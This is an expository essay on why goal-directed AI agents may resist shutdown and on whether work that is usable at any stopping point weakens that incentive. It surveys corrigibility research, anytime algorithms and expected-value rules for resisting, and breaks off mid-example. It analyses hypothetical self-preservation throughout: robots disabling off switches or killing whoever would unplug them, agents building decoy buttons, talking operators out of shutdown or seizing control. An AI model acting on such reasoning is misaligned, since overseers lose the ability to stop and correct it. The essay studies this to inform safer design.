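# Work that is usable at any stopping point and an agent's incentive to resist interruption

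## Why an agent with a task might resist being stopped

An AI system with a goal may have a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it can do nothing more for the goal once it is off. *The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), gave an early and influential version of this argument. AI safety researchers still dispute how strong the reason is. It may depend partly on whether the work leaves a useful result whenever it stops or is worth nothing until the last step.

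*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recounts a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". That only works if the machines let people turn them off.

### Agents, objectives and interruptions

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He did not care whether it ran on neural networks, theorem provers or something else. Such a system is an *agent*, and its goal is its *objective*. When outcomes can be better or worse, and not just reached or missed, one can write the objective as a function that gives each outcome a number, which economists call a utility function.

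The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a robot's only task is to fetch a cup of coffee. Delivering the coffee is worth 1, failing is worth 0, and the robot succeeds 95% of the time when nobody interferes. If there is also a 20% chance that somebody switches it off on the way, the expected value of the trip is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76.

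Omohundro used a theorem from economics to argue that an AI system would choose by expected value. According to the theorem, an agent that does not behave as if it maximizes some expected utility can lose resources and get nothing in return. His example is somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who can therefore drive in circles forever without ending up anywhere better. The theorem doesn't show that any existing AI system avoids such losses, and the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, cautions that it may not be obvious that artificial agents fit the expected-utility model.

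An *interruption* is any outside act that stops an agent's work before the agent would have stopped. It may be a pause, after which the agent resumes the task, or a *shutdown*, after which the agent does no further work on the task. This distinction depends on whether the agent returns to the task, even if it loses power in the meantime. A robot that is unplugged overnight and resumes its job in the morning has only paused, while one that stays on but never returns to its job has undergone a shutdown as far as that job is concerned. An agent mostly loses time in a pause, but in a shutdown it loses everything it would still have done on the task. It often cannot know beforehand which will happen, so it has to weigh both by their probabilities.

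Resistance is harder to define, because stopping takes time. An agent resists when it acts to avoid or delay the interruption, or when it continues the task although it could stop. A train that needs a kilometre to brake is not resisting the signal, and neither is a program that finishes writing a file before it closes.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserts stop requests into recorded sessions of AI agents at work. The agent can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for the sender's digital signature to be checked. The paper includes the signature check because a file the agent reads while working may contain text that imitates an operator's order, and an agent that ignores such text is behaving well. The paper counts an empty or garbled reply as no decision.

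### The instrumental argument

The argument has three steps:

1. The agent has a goal.
2. The agent is likelier to reach the goal if it keeps running.
3. So the agent has a reason to keep running, and with it a reason to prevent its own shutdown.

An agent with a task may have an *instrumental* reason to resist being stopped, meaning that it wants to keep running because this helps it do the task. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess once it is off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro's original paper calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

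In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the point into the instrumental convergence thesis. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) bases its reconstruction of the argument on this thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is one of these intermediate goals. If the thesis is right, we can predict something about how an agent will behave when someone tries to switch it off, even without knowing its final goals.

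The best-known example is a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that such a robot has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might get in the way. On the figures above, disabling the switch raises the expected value of the trip from 0.76 to 0.95, if doing so has no downside for the robot.

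An agent can resist being stopped without fearing death. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot may be entirely indifferent between life and death, other things being equal, and must still avoid death if it would prevent the robot from reaching its goal. They were answering some commentators who had said that an AI has no reason to resist unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. The reason comes from the unfinished task, so the robot in the example no longer has it once the coffee is on the table. The robot would also lose nothing by being switched off partway through if a second robot were certain to finish the errand just as well. Omohundro allows another exception, an agent whose goal is to turn itself off, though he thinks such goals are irrelevant to most real systems.

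An agent may also resist interruption without having reasoned that it should. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, point out that a system that learns from rewards may learn to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the red button that cuts a rewarding sequence short. They also proved that some learning methods already lack this tendency and that others can easily be changed to remove it.

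*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes the chess robot facing a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug it. Killing the roboticist becomes a useful subgoal because nothing in the robot's objective counts against murder. The conclusion depends heavily on that absence. Thorstad objects that the instrumental convergence thesis conflates the claim that something would help an agent reach a goal with the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad would not necessarily rob a bank given the chance, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. This objection seems right, and the three steps still describe one reason among others that an agent would weigh. Whether that reason outweighs the others depends on what else the agent values and how much it stands to lose.

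The third step also assumes that the robot is sure of its objective. "The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, drops that assumption. The robot's goal is to do what the human wants, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch. Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3. Acting at once then has an expected value of 0.4, and switching off has a value of 0. Waiting has an expected value of 0.7, because a human who judges correctly blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. This robot therefore gains by leaving the human able to switch it off. The gain shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain, and a robot that is certain does better to bypass a human who makes mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking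 an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

### An agent that accepts correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked what the opposite of a resisting agent would look like. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, and they ask at least four things of it:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
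- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

"Corrigibility" (2015) uses an agent with a shutdown button as a small model of the whole problem and lists five requirements for the agent's utility function. The function must give the agent an incentive to shut down when the button is pressed. It must give the agent no incentive to prevent the press, and none to cause it. It must favour building other agents only so far as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it must lead the agent to do its ordinary job. The paper reports no known solution that meets all five requirements.

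The difficulty shows up in a short calculation. Suppose the designers promise the agent a value c for shutting down on command. The agent can interfere with the button at a cost χ, which lowers the chance of a press by δ. Let v be what the job is worth, after that cost, if nobody presses, and let p be the chance that nobody presses when the agent leaves the button alone. Interfering then pays whenever

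δ(v − c) > pχ.

Suppose tampering with the switch lowers the coffee robot's payoff by 0.05 and removes the whole one-in-five risk. If c, its payoff for shutting down, is 0, the left side is 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18 and the right side is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so the robot tampers. If c is 0.8, the left side drops to 0.02 and the robot leaves the switch alone. But if c is very high, the robot does best by getting somebody to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose. Soares and colleagues found that in their simple model the designers can remove both incentives by setting c equal to the value available when nobody presses the button, which leaves the agent indifferent to whether it is pressed.

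In that model, c is a reward that designers add by hand. Work that is still valuable when stopped might supply part of that reward without their adding it, provided the agent's objective includes the value of what is left.

### Bounded services

Another approach starts from the task. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that researchers had too often pictured advanced AI as a single agent pursuing broad goals indefinitely. He proposed thinking of it as a collection of services that each do a particular job, some of which develop new services.

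Drexler's recurring example is machine translation. A translation system takes in text and outputs a translation, which completes the job. It may draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, and more such knowledge would improve it, but it has no goal beyond translating the text. Drexler points out that Bostrom's case for instrumental goals applies only to agents whose final goals concern the future. When a task is limited in scope and duration, trying to survive beyond it brings no benefit and wastes resources. So a system that does bounded tasks need not seek to preserve itself, however intelligent it is.

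Drexler argues that optimizing a system harder can make it less dangerous, though many writers assume the opposite. This can happen when the system's objective is limited in space, time and scope and penalizes resource use and side effects. Planning that doesn't help with the job is then wasteful, and stronger optimization tends to remove it, much as the design of a race car rules out carrying a load of passengers. Competition also discourages such planning, since competing systems must deliver their results "in bounded times and with bounded resources".

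The kind of task a system is given therefore matters for safety. Survival can be useful to a system that has to maximize a company's profits without limit, and useless to an equally capable system that only has to translate a sentence. Drexler did not think that the services model removes the danger. He wrote that people will want AI systems that plan and act in the world, and that some of these do resemble the agents in the instrumental argument. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he thought that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had diverged far from what he had anticipated.

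There is a gap in the proposal, though, and the coffee robot falls into it. Fetching one cup of coffee is a bounded task. It is over in minutes, and the three steps still apply until the cup arrives. A limit on the task removes the reason to survive afterwards and leaves the reason to survive until then. For a single sentence of translation "until then" is a moment, and resistance would hardly repay the effort. The software agents that Biyani and colleagues study work through many steps on each task, and somebody can interrupt them at any of these. (Drexler's costs on side effects would help here too, if the designers remember to charge for tampering with the switch.)

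An agent may have less reason to resist interruption when its unfinished work is already useful, because it loses less by stopping. For example, a route planner that stops early can still show the best route it has found. A half-built bridge carries no traffic, so an agent doing that kind of work would lose the whole value of the finished job if interrupted, which may give it more reason to resist.

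## What makes a task usable at any stopping point

Computer scientists have studied programs like the route planner since the 1980s, because of time limits rather than worries about shutdown. A robot that must act within two seconds can't use a plan that takes ten seconds to compute, so they wanted programs that had some plan ready whenever time ran out.

### Anytime algorithms

Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, named such programs *anytime algorithms*. They describe a robot beside a conveyor belt. Objects arrive at irregular intervals, and the robot must recognize and react to each one before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses an image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly. A recognition program that always takes five seconds would leave the extra time unused when an object comes alone, and would have no answer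 in time when several come together.

Dean and Boddy gave anytime algorithms three characteristics:

- They can stop and later resume at almost no cost.
- They return some answer whenever they stop for good.
- Their answers improve in a well-behaved way as they run longer.

The first characteristic keeps the overhead of a pause low, and the other two limit what a shutdown destroys. Dean and Boddy thought the last two were what really set these algorithms apart from traditional ones.

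Zilberstein (1994) explains in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* that programmers used to abort a program when nobody needed its result any more, or suspend it while the computer did something more urgent. Anytime algorithms added a third reason to interrupt a program: the result is already good enough. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveys ways of managing these algorithms in domains where computing the best possible answer is infeasible or not worthwhile.

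The *performance profile* of an algorithm is a curve that gives the quality of its answer for each amount of computing time. Drawing one requires a way to measure quality. Zilberstein's 1994 paper lists three measures that had proved useful: how certain the answer is, how close it is to the exact answer, and how detailed it is. A medical program's diagnosis might become more certain as the program runs, while a travel planner might start with a correct list of cities and fill in the streets later. The profile also depends on the input, since a good algorithm may still do badly with a blurred photograph. People usually don't know the curve for a particular problem beforehand, so they have to rely on averages over similar problems.

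Researchers usually assume that the quality of an answer never falls as the algorithm runs. A search can guarantee this by replacing its current answer only with a better one. But the guarantee applies only to quality as the algorithm measures it, and the world may change while the algorithm runs. Dean and Boddy point out that a robot working from old sensor readings may produce less useful plans the longer it spends planning.

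Another common assumption is diminishing returns, meaning that each extra minute adds no more than the one before. This is plausible for a lot of work. *Periodic Reward-Based Scheduling and Its Application to Power-Aware Real-Time Systems* (Aydin, Melhem and Mossé, 2004) lists image and speech processing, robot navigation and database queries among the applications that fit it. But an anytime algorithm doesn't strictly need diminishing returns, because one that improved at a constant rate would still have a usable answer whenever it stopped.

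### A route search, step by step

Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, in *ARA*, turned a standard route-finding method called A-star into an anytime algorithm. They illustrate it on a small grid with some blocked cells, where a step to any of the eight neighbouring cells costs 1. A-star gives each cell that it might explore next a score:

score = g + ε × h

Here g is the length of the best path found so far from the start to that cell, and h, which must never be too high, estimates the remaining distance. The search always continues from the cell with the lowest score. If ε is 1, it finds a shortest route.

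A larger ε makes the search greedier. Take one cell that is 4 steps from the start with an estimated 6 to go, and another that is 8 steps from the start with an estimated 2 to go. With ε = 1, they both score 10. With ε = 2.5, they score 19 and 13, so the search continues from the second cell, which seems closer to the goal. The search usually reaches the goal sooner this way. Its route may be longer than necessary, but never more than 2.5 times as long as the shortest one.

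The anytime version starts greedy and becomes more careful:

1. With ε = 2.5, it explores 13 cells and has a route at most 2.5 times the shortest length.
2. With ε = 1.5, it reuses its earlier work and explores only 1 more cell. Its route is now at most 1.5 times the shortest length.
3. With ε = 1, it explores another 9 cells, and its route is a shortest one.

If somebody stops this search after 18 cells, they get a route at most 50% longer than the shortest one. If they stop an ordinary A-star search at the same point, they get no route, because it finds one only at the end, after exploring 20 cells. The anytime search needs 23 explorations, so it takes slightly longer to find the best route. On a bigger problem, planning the movements of a simulated robot arm, Likhachev and colleagues measured 5.5 minutes for the anytime search and 5.3 for the ordinary one. When they planned paths for an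 outdoor rover, the anytime search found a first plan after 0.6 seconds and the best plan after 25.

Even this search has no answer during its first 12 cells. "Usable at any stopping point" nearly always means usable at any point after the first answer, and how soon that answer comes matters a good deal.

### Algorithms that need to know their deadline

*Contract algorithms* also give better answers when they have more time, but they must be given their time limit at the start. Zilberstein contrasts them with *interruptible* algorithms, which can be stopped at any moment. A contract algorithm stopped early may yield nothing useful, just as a cook who times a roast for eight o'clock has nothing to serve at half past seven.

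Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues note in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (2002) that contract algorithms remain popular because they are often easier to design and maintain. They also describe a simple method, published by Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein in 1991, for making any contract algorithm interruptible. You run the algorithm with a limit of 1 minute, then restart it with a limit of 2 minutes, then 4, then 8, and so on. When somebody interrupts, you hand over the result of the last finished run. At any time t after the first minute, that run lasted at least t/4.

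The factor of four comes from the worst possible moment to interrupt, which is just before a run finishes. The runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes are over by minute 15, and the 16-minute run would end at minute 31. Suppose the interruption comes a second before that. The best finished result is the one from the 8-minute run, and the 31 minutes have gone as follows:

- 16 minutes on the run that didn't finish, which is twice 8.
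- 8 minutes on the run whose result you have.
- 7 minutes on the earlier runs, which is almost 8 again.

That makes nearly four times 8, and the ratio creeps closer to four as the runs get longer.

Growth rates other than doubling give a larger penalty. If each run is a times as long as the one before, the penalty is a²/(a − 1), according to *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020). The penalty is 4 when a is 2, and 4.5 when a is 1.5 or 3. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 1999 proof that no schedule on a single processor can have a penalty below 4. Under mild assumptions, doubling is the only kind of schedule that achieves 4, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025). The penalty is smaller when several processors work in parallel. Bernstein and colleagues' formula gives about 2.6 for two processors and 2.1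 for three.

The penalty applies to time, and how much quality is lost depends on the performance profile. Suppose a contract algorithm's quality after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/10), which has diminishing returns. At 40 minutes, a run planned for that deadline would have a quality of 0.98, while the doubling schedule guarantees only the quality of a 10-minute run, or 0.63. At two hours, the schedule guarantees 0.95, compared with nearly 1 for a run planned for that deadline.

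It helps to know roughly when the interruption will come. Angelopoulos and Kamali imagine a diagnostic system that doctors will probably consult just before a scheduled operation. The system can stretch or shrink its doubling schedule so that a long run finishes exactly then. If the prediction is right, the penalty drops to 2. But if the interruption comes a moment early, the longest run is unfinished and the penalty returns to its worst case of 4. They therefore suggest aiming to finish somewhat before the predicted time, which gives up some of the benefit but tolerates small errors.

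For some work, the designer can choose whether it is usable when stopped, and making it usable takes a known amount of extra computing. This works only if each run can start from scratch without doing harm, which is true of a calculation but not of building a bridge. The shorter runs also have to produce something. If the task is to find a proof, several short runs that each fail to find one leave nothing to use.

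### Mandatory and optional parts

Many jobs are worth nothing at first but become usable well before they are finished. Such jobs arise in real-time computing, where programs have to deliver results by a deadline. Aydin and colleagues point out that for many applications an approximate result, such as a fuzzy image or the rough position of a radar target, is good enough if it arrives on time, although the field traditionally assumed that a task has no value if it misses its deadline.

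Liu, Lin and Natarajan, in *Scheduling Real-Time, Periodic Jobs Using Imprecise Results*, described these jobs in 1987 with a function C(t), the correctness of the result after t units of work. Let m be the least time in which the job can produce an acceptable result, and T the time it needs to finish. Then:

- C(t) = 0 when t is less than m.
- C(t) lies between 0 and 1, and never falls, when t is between m and T.
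- C(t) = 1 once t passes T.

Later work on this model, which engineers call *imprecise computation*, splits each task into two parts. *Scheduling hard real-time jobs that allow imprecise results* (Chung, 1989) describes a *mandatory part*, which must finish to produce an acceptable result, and an *optional part*, which then reduces the error. The system may end the task at any time during the optional part.

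Liu and colleagues use the example of Newton's method, which solves an equation by repeatedly improving a guess. To find the square root of 2 from a first guess of 1, it produces 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, which is correct to within a few millionths. They ran such calculations on a system called Concord, in which a separate program, the supervisor, saves the latest guess and an estimate of its error as the calculation runs. Because the supervisor is separate, the last saved guess survives if the system ends the calculation halfway through a round. The supervisor passes that guess to whoever requested the result, who decides whether it is good enough. The supervisor can also skip saving a guess that is worse than the one before, so the saved results keep improving even if some rounds make the guess worse.

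An interruption during the mandatory part wastes all the work done so far, while one during the optional part somewhat lowers the quality of the result. An agent with this kind of job is therefore in much the same position as the bridge builder until time m, and as the route planner after that.

Repeated interruptions can matter even when each one does little harm. Chung separates jobs whose errors accumulate from jobs whose errors don't. In video processing, one blurred frame has no effect on the next. In radar tracking, Aydin and colleagues explain, errors build up from one reading to the next, so the system has to complete the optional part every so often.

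### Four value profiles

A performance profile describes the quality of an answer, and researchers generally assume it never falls. For agents that act in the world, we need a slightly different curve, the *value profile* V(t), which gives what the work is worth if it stops for good at time t. This value includes any mess the agent leaves behind, so it can fall, and it can go below zero if the unfinished work is worse than none.

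The table shows four profiles with made-up numbers, where a finished job is worth 1 and an unstarted job is worth 0.

| Profile | A quarter done | Half done | Three quarters done | Finished | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 1 | Literature review |
| Steady | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Translation of a manual |
| Completion-only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Proof |
| Dips below zero | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | Data migration |

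Jobs with a diminishing or steady profile are *anytime tasks* because their product is usable whenever work stops and tends to improve as work continues. A *completion-only task* is worth nothing until its last step is done. How much an agent loses from an interruption depends on how much more the product's value would have risen.

How a task's value builds up over time depends on how the agent does the task as well as on the task itself. A literature review has diminishing returns if the agent starts with the most important papers and writes up each one as it reads. The first ten papers may contain most of what the reader needs, and the hundredth may only add a footnote. If the agent instead reads for four days and writes everything on the fifth, the same review becomes a completion-only task.

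Translating a user manual adds value at a fairly steady rate, since every finished chapter helps somebody and no chapter is worth much more than the others. But half a translated contract is nearly useless to two companies that want to sign it.

A proof that lacks one step doesn't prove its theorem. Unfinished attempts sometimes contain smaller results that mathematicians can use elsewhere, in which case the curve isn't quite flat. Dean and Boddy's version of this profile, "one-shot improvement", stays at zero until a fixed time and then jumps to its full height. They remark that in many scheduling problems, spending less than the full time on a job yields nothing.

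In a data migration, an agent moves a company's customer records from an old database to a new one. Before it starts, the old database works. Halfway through, the records are split between the two, and perhaps neither database can handle an order properly. If the agent stops there, the company is worse off than if it had never begun, so the curve goes below zero. The usual performance profiles in the scheduling literature don't have this shape, because a calculation that stops early normally leaves the world as it was.

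Some curves fall in between. Aydin and colleagues include a convex curve, on which most of the benefit comes late, so such a job behaves much like a completion-only task for most of its length. A real-time task with mandatory and optional parts has a curve that is flat at first and then rises. Judging from everyday experience, I suspect this last shape is the most common in practice.

### Language models stopped in the middle of their reasoning

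Engineers can divide a neural network into mandatory and optional parts. Yao, Hao and colleagues (2020) did this with a machine vision network in *Scheduling Real-time Deep Learning Services as Imprecise Computations*. Their system skipped the least necessary optional parts when time was short. Overall accuracy rose by 10 to 20%, and the system missed almost no deadlines.

Nobody designed today's language models around this division, but many of them write out their reasoning at length, in a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models behave like anytime algorithms, using programming problems and mathematics problems that ranged from school exercises to competition questions. For each problem, they let a model finish its reasoning and measured the length of the trace. They then cut the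 trace at points between 10% and 90% of that length and inserted a marker that closes the reasoning, so that the model had to answer from the partial trace.

Accuracy mostly rose with the cut-off point, as it should for an anytime algorithm. Exceptions included coding tasks on which a late interruption gave slightly better results than no interruption.

However, the models didn't always stop reasoning at the marker. On the harder problems, a model that was cut off early often kept working inside its answer, which made the answer much longer, sometimes ten times as long as the one it gave after full reasoning. In the programming tasks, it often did this work in code comments. Wu and colleagues call this *reasoning leakage*. It means the curve overstates what the models had done before the cut, since some of the accuracy at the 30% mark comes from work done afterward. When the researchers made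 the models state a mathematical answer immediately in a fixed format, the answers usually got shorter and accuracy fell. That second curve is probably the better estimate of what the models had worked out before the interruption.

Wu and colleagues also tried a gentler interruption, in which they gave the model an instruction such as "Please answer faster" and let it continue reasoning. This did little harm on easy problems. On harder ones, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which the paper calls *panic*, and accuracy fell by up to 30%. With one model on competition mathematics, a method that gets models to reason in short drafts raised the share of panicked answers from 3.8% to 13.1%.

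Changing the problem midway did the most damage. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when a correction arrived late in the reasoning, often because the model doubted that the correction was genuine and continued with the original problem. Adding a short note, written as if by the model, to confirm that the correction came from the user fixed this on the easier mathematics problems but only partly on the harder ones.

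These results come mainly from models whose weights anyone can download, since companies that sell access to their own models generally don't let outsiders interrupt the reasoning. The strongest models may do better, and Wu and colleagues propose training with simulated interruptions as a next step. Each test was also a single question with a single answer. If an agent is interrupted while editing files or sending messages, its partial work remains, and we can't infer the state of those files from the accuracy of an early answer.

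The experiments measure how good a partial answer is. They provide no evidence about whether a model would resist interruption, because the researchers cut the trace themselves and the model could not prevent or postpone the cut. In reasoning leakage, the model was producing the answer that the marker asked for, working step by step as it normally does, although this may look like a refusal to stop. To test for resistance, an experimenter would have to give the model a way to avoid the interruption and see whether the model used it more often when it had more to lose.

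## What an interruption costs the agent, step by step

Five premises underlie the argument that an agent has little reason to resist interruption when its unfinished work is already useful. Several papers on shutdown contain parts of this argument, but no published work seems to set it out in full, so the premises and the rule below are a reconstruction.

### Five premises

1. The task's product is usable at every stopping point.
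2. The agent's own objective credits that partial product, and goes on crediting it after the agent has stopped.
3. An interruption therefore costs the agent only the further improvement it would have made.
4. That further improvement is small.
5. The agent resists only when it expects to gain more by resisting than resisting costs.

It follows that the agent has only a weak reason to resist.

Suppose a program that plans delivery routes has found a 103-kilometre route after ten minutes, and another hour would probably shorten it to 101. The drivers can use the 103-kilometre route immediately. If the program's objective is to keep their route short, stopping it at ten minutes loses only a 2-kilometre improvement, so it has little reason to interfere with anyone who wants to stop it.

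How much the program loses from an interruption depends on what its objective counts. If the objective counted only routes that the program had proved to be the shortest, a program interrupted before it finished the proof would score nothing, although the drivers would be no worse off than before. It would also score nothing if the objective stopped counting the route once the program stopped running.

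How much the agent loses by being interrupted also depends on how much improvement is left. A program that has just started has nearly all of its improvement ahead of it, and one with an endless supply of deliveries to plan may always have more to improve.

The last premise assumes that the agent weighs expected values. The argument wouldn't apply to a language model that had merely learned a habit of finishing what it starts, because such a model might keep going even with nothing to gain.

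### The rule for resisting

If the agent's objective credits the work in full, the value profile V(t) is also the agent's *secured value*, the amount it keeps if somebody interrupts it at time t. Let W(t) be the final value that the agent expects, at time t, if the work continues. The *interruption loss* is the difference between them:

L(t) = W(t) − V(t)

Now suppose somebody tries to shut the agent down at time t. If the agent does nothing about it, it has some chance q of continuing anyway. Resisting raises that chance by d and has a cost k, which the agent pays whether or not it succeeds. The two options have these expected values:

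- Not resisting: q × W + (1 − q) × V
- Resisting: (q + d) × W + (1 − q − d) × V − k

Subtracting one from the other leaves d × (W − V) − k, so the agent resists if

d × L(t) > k.

The chance q has dropped out, though it still limits d, because resistance can't raise the chance of continuing above 100%.

In this rule, V takes the place of c, the reward for shutting down in the model of Soares and colleagues.

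Suppose an anytime task and a completion-only task have the same expected final value W, and V(t) is the value of the anytime work usable at time t. An agent interrupted at time t loses W − V(t) on the anytime task and all of W on the completion-only task, so the loss on the anytime task is smaller by V(t). At the start V(t) is zero, so the two losses are equal. A translator interrupted before translating a word loses the full value of the job, even if a partial translation would have been useful later.

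The comparison also holds only if both jobs have the same final value. An agent interrupted when an anytime job worth 1,000 units is half done loses the remaining 500 units, five times as much as it would lose on a completion-only job worth 100.

### A ten-hour job

In this example, a job takes ten hours and is worth about 100 units when finished. With d = 0.5 and k = 20, the agent resists whenever its interruption loss is above 40. The table gives the loss for three value profiles: diminishing returns, V = 100(1 − 2^(−t)), where each hour adds half of the remaining value; steady progress, V = 10t; and a completion-only job that is certain to succeed.

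| Hours worked | Diminishing returns | Steady progress | Completion-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | 80 | 100 |
| 5 | 3 | 50 | 100 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

With diminishing returns, the agent has no reason to resist after about 1.3 hours. With steady progress, that point comes at hour 6. With the completion-only job, the agent resists until the end. (If success were uncertain, its loss would be smaller to begin with, and if half-finished work did harm, the loss could be larger than 100.)

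All three agents resist a shutdown at hour 0, but they differ if they must decide at that point whether to tamper with the switch as a precaution. Suppose an interruption, if one comes, is equally likely at any moment of the ten hours. The relevant loss is then the average over the whole job, which is about 14 units with diminishing returns, 50 with steady progress and 100 with the completion-only job. At the same d and k, only the agent with diminishing returns leaves the switch alone. So an agent that has produced nothing yet may still have less reason to tamper because it expects to have something soon.

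These figures apply when the interruption is a shutdown. If it is equally likely to be a shutdown or a pause, and the agent loses nothing in a pause, the expected loss halves and the agent resists only while L(t) is above 80. It would then stop resisting at hour 2 with steady progress, and after about 20 minutes with diminishing returns. The agent with the completion-only job would still resist throughout.

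### Why the cost of resisting matters so much

If resisting has no downside, an agent that follows the rule resists whenever it has anything to lose, so even the agent with a tenth of a unit left at hour 9 would resist.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general result of this kind in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent somebody from pressing it, or try to get somebody to press it. Under six conditions, such as having consistent preferences and thinking at least one step ahead, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press. Even a weak preference is enough, but the theorem assumes that trying uses up nothing the agent needs and that the agent doesn't mind having tampered, which amounts to setting k at zero.

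Even a slight increase in k, the amount an agent loses by resisting, shortens the time it resists. In the ten-hour example, both agents would resist to the end if k were 0. When k is 1 unit, the agent with diminishing returns resists for 5.6 hours and the one with steady progress for 9.8.

Thornley gives two kinds of reason an agent might leave the button alone. Tampering uses time and computing power that could go into the task, and the agent may be averse to tampering as such. Both belong in k, but Thornley doubts that either is enough to prevent tampering.

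Thornley's example about resources is an agent that discovers facts. It can find 50 facts in the first period and then let people shut it down, or spend the first period preventing the shutdown and find 101 facts in the second. Thornley argues that to be of much use, an agent has to be patient enough to prefer 101 facts later to 50 now. Such an agent prevents the shutdown, even though a shutdown would leave the 50 facts intact. In terms of the rule, d is 1, k is 50 and the interruption loss is 101. The agent gets full credit for partial work but still resists because so much work is still to come.

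Thornley points out that people could train an agent not to block its shutdown button and still not know whether it had learned a general aversion to interfering or only an aversion to blocking. An agent with only the narrower aversion might still build a decoy button or talk its operators out of pressing the real one. Even a general aversion might be too weak if an unusually good opportunity came along.

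An agent doing anytime work has less to lose from an interruption, so a weaker aversion is enough to stop it from resisting. Anytime work doesn't make a narrow aversion more general, however. With 100 units at stake and d at 0.5, the aversion has to be worth 50 units to stop the agent from resisting. With 25 units at stake, it has to be worth only 12.5.

The closest published relative of the rule is a cost threshold. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an agent that earns one unit of reward per step and faces a probability p of permanent shutdown at each step. It values a reward one step away at a fraction γ of what the same reward would be worth now. For a one-off cost, it can seize control for good, and the attempt always succeeds. It does so if the cost is below

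γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The first term is the value of collecting the reward forever, starting from the next step, and the second is what the agent expects to collect if it cooperates. With γ at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per step, the threshold is 48.75, so the agent would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to eliminate the risk. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% risk, it would give up only 3.7 steps' worth.

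In this model, a shutdown takes away none of the reward the agent has already earned, so by that standard its work is usable at any stopping point. The agent will still give up a great deal to continue, because there is always more reward to earn. To represent an agent that shares human values, Saklakov makes its cost of confrontation enormous, which rules out the takeover by assumption.

Another approach is to leave k small and remove the gain. In *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley proposes creating agents that have no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown. Such an agent won't give up anything to change when it is shut down, so people only have to make sure that interfering always requires at least a small sacrifice. Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. In one example, an agent collects coins on a grid and can press a button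 that gives it three extra moves. An ordinary agent presses it to collect a second coin, while an agent trained on this principle chooses at random whether to press it, however many coins the extra moves would bring. Anytime work doesn't have this drawback, since the agent still wants to do more, only not very much more.

### When a request to stop is news

The analysis so far would apply equally to a power cut. But people usually have a reason for stopping an agent, such as that its work may be going wrong or may no longer be needed. An agent that wants its work to be useful should take these possibilities into account.

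The rule can account for this because W(t) is an expectation, which new information can change. Suppose the agent with steady progress is translating a manual. At hour 2, the remaining work is worth 80 units if the client still wants the manual and nothing otherwise. The agent is initially 95% sure that the client still wants it. It also believes there is a 90% chance that the client would ask it to stop if they no longer wanted the manual, and a 2% chance that they would ask by mistake if they still did. The client then asks it to stop.

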